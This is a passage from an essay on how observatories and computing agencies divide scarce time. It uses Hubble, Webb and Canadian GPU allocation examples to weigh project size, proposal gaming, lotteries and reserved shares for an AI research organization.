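Reid compared the size of each request with the number of orbits its committee could award. Success rates dropped once a request exceeded about a quarter of that number. The practical limit was 250 orbits for the main committee, which had about 1,000, and 35 to 40 for a panel with 100 to 160. Astronomers understood this and tailored their proposals to fit.

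The limit then fell without anyone intending it. As proposals increased, the number of panels grew from nine in Cycle 11 to 14 in Cycle 20, so each panel had fewer orbits to give. STScI tried subsidizing the panels from a central pool, and in Cycle 21 it gave medium-sized programs their own share too. A research organization could make the same mistake by dividing its GPU-hours among teams. If the invented organization split 10,000 GPU-hours equally among five teams, only proposals B and D would fit within a team's 2,000.

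Hubble proposals now fall into four size classes. According to STScI's *HST Proposal Categories*, the institute sets each class's share of orbits so that proposals of all sizes have similar chances of selection. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) reports that the largest class and Treasury programs (which produce data for many studies at once) together received 26% of the orbits. Four of the chosen programs need more than 100 orbits each, counting time in later cycles, which is nearly as many such programs as in the first eight cycles combined.

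Medium programs are still accepted less often. In Cycle 33 the panels accepted 12 of 98, or 12%, compared with 19% of all general proposals. Cycle 34 may be similar. Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, reports requests for 6,281 medium-program orbits, about nine times the 675 available, compared with about seven times for the two smaller classes.

Large proposals for time on the James Webb Space Telescope succeed about as often as others. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that one in 11.1 large proposals succeeded, compared with one in 9.6 of the smallest and one in 14.2 of the next size up.

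Reserving a share of telescope time for large programs doesn't necessarily make room for very large ones. Shapley, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) say in *Why a Multi-Cycle Treasury Program is Essential to Maximize JWST's Scientific Contributions* that the biggest program on distant galaxies a Webb committee has approved took 368 hours. They want programs of 1,000 to 2,000 hours. STScI expects about 1,400 hours for all large and Treasury programs in Cycle 6, according to *JWST New Features and Updates*. A quarter of that is 350 hours, close to the 368-hour maximum. The match may be a coincidence, since the committees approved the distant-galaxy programs in earlier cycles and spread some of them over several cycles.

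Hubble's most ambitious surveys often bypassed the ordinary committees. The Hubble Deep Field, which spent ten days in 1995 photographing an apparently empty patch of sky, used time that the institute's director could assign freely. Shapley and colleagues argue that the project would never have passed normal review. A special call later produced three programs of 524 to 902 orbits, and about a third of the time came from the director. The 420 astronomers who signed the paper want a similar call for Webb, but they would benefit from one, and successes such as the Deep Field are easier to remember than large programs that disappointed.

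### Other ways to weigh size

The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory lets reviewers weigh a proposal's size themselves. NRAO's *Proposal Assessment* tells them that a goal worth 4 hours of telescope time may not be worth 80. This amounts to judging value per hour, since a goal that justifies 80 hours would have to be 20 times as valuable as one that just justifies 4. Under Hubble's system, an 80-orbit program competes mainly with other large programs, so it doesn't have to be worth more than twenty 4-orbit ones. An observatory can combine the two approaches by ranking proposals on value per hour within each size class.

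Canada's national computing competition gives most applicants part of what they ask for. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) measures GPU time in units that give faster chips more weight. In 2025 it had 19,475 unit-years of capacity and requests for 43,862. It awarded 13,673, which was 31% of the requests and 70% of the capacity. Researchers without an award can still use GPUs when they are available.

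The slides *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022) explain how the competition cut requests for ordinary processors. An application that scored higher than 85% of the others would start with 85% of its request. A second reduction then took more from larger requests, with a top rate of 38%. These are some of the worked examples, in core-years (one processor core for a year):

| Score out of 5 | Requested | Awarded | Share awarded |
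|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4,320 | 2,792 | 65% |
| 4.7 | 161 | 146 | 91% |
| 4.0 | 225 | 158 | 70% |
| 4.0 | 2,700 | 1,300 | 48% |
| 3.0 | 309 | 115 | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1,900 | 230 | 12% |

Partial awards suit projects that can be scaled down. If a project like proposal A would produce no result with half of its GPU-hours, Hubble's practice of accepting a proposal in full or rejecting it is safer.

Scaling also gives applicants a reason to exaggerate. A team with a score of 4.0 that needs 1,300 core-years has to ask for 2,700. If the rules let it split that request into twelve of 225 core-years, each with the same score, it would get 1,896. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says that applicants mostly ask for more GPU time than they use. It attributes this to the difficulty of estimating, but receiving an average of 31% of what they request probably also encourages applicants to ask for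 more.

### Why committees prefer small projects

One explanation is that small projects really do yield more per unit. Reid cites a 2010 analysis that found small Hubble programs produced more papers and citations per orbit, although papers from large programs had more citations each. Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues found in *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) that both small and very large programs tend to be especially productive for the time they use.

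Size may matter less than how many people can use the results. Reid lists two Cycle 11 programs of similar size. GOODS, a survey of galaxies, used 398 orbits and had led to 596 papers by 2015. PANS, which looked for distant supernovae, used 420 orbits and had led to 35. (A supernova program may answer one important question in a few papers, so this isn't a fair measure of their value.)

Comparing the large and small projects that only just won can help show whether committees choose too few large projects, which averages can't show. Suppose small programs average 4 papers per ten orbits and large ones average 3, but the weakest accepted small program yields 1 per ten orbits and the weakest accepted large one yields 2. Moving orbits from small programs to large ones could then increase the total number of papers, even though small programs have the better average.

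Another explanation is that committees, according to Reid, generally want to please as many applicants as possible, and a large program uses time that could please ten people. The quarter-of-the-budget pattern supports this. If small programs were favored only because they yield more per orbit, the success rate should drop at roughly the same number of orbits in every committee. Instead, the drop came at about six times as many orbits in the main committee as in the panels. This isn't proof, because the main committee and the panels judged different proposals, and a large request is also less likely to fit into what remains of a small budget.

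An organization could test this explanation by asking one group of reviewers to rate each proposal's value per GPU-hour and another to choose a set of proposals within the budget. If the second group often rejects large projects that the first group rated highly and that would have fit within the budget, it is probably trying to fund more people.

The third possibility is that large projects' benefits arrive late and committees undercount them. Shaw and colleagues found that some papers go on collecting citations for more than 20 years, and that citations in the first decade poorly predict which papers will collect the most. Papers by astronomers who reuse Hubble's archived data now outnumber those by the original observers by more than three to one. A committee that judged programs by their own teams' papers after three years would miss most of these later citations and archival papers.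 Comparing the same programs after three years and again after fifteen would test this explanation. If large programs gain on small ones over that time, early counts are biased against them.

All three explanations may be partly right, and they call for different responses. If small projects really yield more, the organization should keep funding them. If reviewers like to say yes, it should change who decides or set aside a share for large projects. If benefits arrive late, it should correct the value estimates.

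### What a published ratio encourages

Applicants gain by asking for too much under Canada's formula, but by asking for too little if an organization ranks proposals by value per GPU-hour and accepts them whole. Proposal F, worth 48 points, needs 8,000 GPU-hours and so scores 6 points per thousand. If its proposer claims it needs only 4,000, it scores 12 points per thousand and ranks above Proposal A.

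The usual rule for stopping projects then rewards the proposer. After 4,000 hours, F has no result but needs only 4,000 more to produce 48 points, so it still scores 12 and should continue. A proposer who understands the rule can get an 8,000-hour project approved by requesting 4,000 hours at a time, even if a request for all 8,000 would have been rejected.

Splitting a proposal openly can be useful. The first 1,000 hours of E's search are worth 14 points, so that part should rank above A even though the full search doesn't. Splitting distorts the ranking when a team counts the same value in more than one part. If A's team submitted two 3,000-hour halves and claimed 45 of the 60 points for each, both would score 15 points per 1,000 hours instead of 10. Each half would also need its own review.

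A team can also move work onto an input that the ratio leaves out. Suppose C's team cuts 1,000 GPU-hours of repeat runs, and reviewers then spend 15 extra hours deciding whether the result is real. C's score rises from 15 to 22.5 points per thousand GPU-hours, which moves it up the list. But at the shadow prices calculated earlier for the case with two scarce resources, the change saves GPU time worth 6.5 points and uses reviewer time worth 10 points, so the organization loses 3.5 points overall.

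Promised value is the easiest number to inflate because it is the hardest to check. D's value estimate assumes an 8% chance that a clear result would change a decision. Raising this to 16% would double the estimate, and no single outcome could show that 16% was wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against understated GPU-hours is a hard cap, which stops a project when it has used the hours it asked for. This works only if the organization enforces it, which can be painful. Stopping F at 4,000 hours would forfeit 48 points that another 4,000 hours would have earned. A milder version lets the project finish but takes the extra hours from the same team's next allocation. That penalizes honest mistakes too, so it should probably allow a margin of about 20%.

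The organization can also compare past estimates with actual use. If a team's last few projects used 1.5 times what it had estimated, the organization could multiply the team's next estimate by 1.5, or by 1.25 while the record is short. New teams would start with the average multiplier for all teams. The comparison should cover completed work as well as hours. Canada sensibly considers evidence of past GPU use when it makes awards, but such a rule can tempt people to run unnecessary jobs to protect next year's award.

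Someone other than the proposer can supply the probabilities used to estimate a project's value. This takes reviewer time but probably loses little accuracy, since the agents in Kanke's study forecast their own experiments no better than fresh copies did. The organization can also ask the proposer to name the decision the project could change, then check a year later whether that decision changed. Over many projects, this would show who tends to exaggerate. It would also make proposers reluctant to suggest long shots, unless the organization judges them on whether their probabilities were right on average rather than on each result.

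Reviewer time is harder to value when proposals take little effort to write. Webb received 2,930 proposals for Cycle 5, a record for any major observatory. STScI has warned that people who lead Cycle 6 proposals may have to review for the next cycle or name a colleague who will. Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024) describes a similar rule at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, where a team that doesn't submit its reviews is disqualified. Critics there complain that students may do the reviewing and that nobody discusses the proposals. ALMA still sends the proposals that request the most time, about 40 of 1,700 a year, to a panel.

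A limit on submissions is cruder but takes less work. Almeida (2026) writes in *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* that the US National Institutes of Health introduced its cap after one investigator submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. The drawback is that someone's seventh idea has to wait, even if it is the best. Asking a team to choose its best six seems reasonable when its agents can write 40 proposals overnight. Submitting many proposals may not help anyway. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz say, anecdotally, that the people who submitted the most Webb proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted.

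Choosing at random among nearly tied proposals gives applicants less to gain from small exaggerations. The consultant Alison Hatt recommends that facilities accept the best proposals, reject the worst, and draw lots among those in the middle, according to Physics Today. Facilities were considering this in 2024 but had not adopted it. Reid found that only 67% of the proposals accepted in Hubble's Cycle 21 would have won on the panels' preliminary grades, which suggests that the middle is wide.

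With a lottery, lowering an estimate by 5% no longer moves a proposal above the cutoff, although a larger misstatement can still get it into the draw. Splitting a project into several entries also improves its chances, so a lottery needs a limit on submissions. A lottery can also disadvantage large projects. If the organization draws a 6,000-hour project when only 4,000 hours remain and skips it, small projects will win more often than they should. It could instead save the remaining hours for the next quarter.

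A lottery also produces evidence about whether large projects get too little, because the organization can compare large and small projects that won a draw at the same cut-off. Without the lottery it may never get an answer, though with only a handful of draws a year, getting one would take a long time.

### A share for slow theoretical work

Theoretical alignment work, such as an attempt to define what it means for a model to be honest, may go years without a result that changes a decision. It is a good candidate for a reserved share, but the share has to be of the scarcest resource. For example, the threat-model paper, D, already ranks first by value per GPU-hour. It needs protection when reviewer hours are scarce, and reserving GPU-hours would not help it then.

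Reserving capacity for a large project can reduce the total value of the work funded. With 25,000 GPU-hours and 70 reviewer hours, the organization funds E, F, A and C for 183 points. If it reserves 40 reviewer hours for D, the remaining 30 are enough only for A and E, and the total falls to 114, including 24 for D. The reserve is worthwhile only if D is really worth at least 93 points. If D's proposer first made the argument easier to check, so that it needed 15 reviewer hours, D would displace only C and would have to be worth at least 45.

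Supporters of a share are therefore claiming that the estimates are too low by some factor, and they should say what the factor is and why. They have some good reasons. Like Hubble's archive, a theoretical idea can inform many later projects that won't appear in the proposal. Early theory may also direct AI researchers to problems they would otherwise neglect. And quarterly re-ranking puts three-year projects at a disadvantage, because a project without results yet can lose its place every quarter to a quicker one.

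Committing support for several cycles at once is a simpler way to solve part of that last problem. Astronomers can request Hubble time in up to three cycles at once, or five for long-term monitoring, if the science requires it. An organization could promise a theorist six quarters of support with one serious review in the middle. This protects the project from being re-ranked too often without lowering the standard for starting it.

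The main objection to reserved shares is that they protect weak projects. If the share exceeds the supply of good proposals, the organization will fund bad ones to use it up, and people will relabel ordinary work as theory to qualify. People can also excuse a lack of results by saying the benefits will come later, since a project that will never produce anything looks much the same after two years as one that needs five.

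A high success rate for one type of proposal is a warning sign that the committee may have lowered its standard. STScI encourages long-term monitoring proposals through a special initiative. Hubble accepted 14 of 28 in Cycle 33, compared with 19% of all proposals. Webb accepted 5 of 49 in Cycle 5, close to its overall rate of 9% (STScI, *JWST Cycle 5*, 2026). Hubble's high rate could also mean that the proposals were unusually good, and with only 28 proposals it could partly be luck.

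Equal success rates don't prove that each field's share is right, because success rates depend on how many people apply. At Webb, each panel starts with hours in proportion to what its proposals request, so a field can gain time by asking for more. That would be easy to exploit with agents writing proposals. A research organization would do better to fix each share in advance, set a minimum standard for proposals, and return unused hours to the general pool.

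The share should also start small. A tenth of 70 reviewer hours is 7 a quarter, too little for D as written. Saved over a year, it comes to 28 hours, enough for the shorter version with 13 left over. The organization could then compare what D achieved per reviewer hour with what its least valuable ordinary project achieved, and enlarge or end the share on that basis. Theory often takes more than a year to judge, so the organization should decide at the start how long it will wait.
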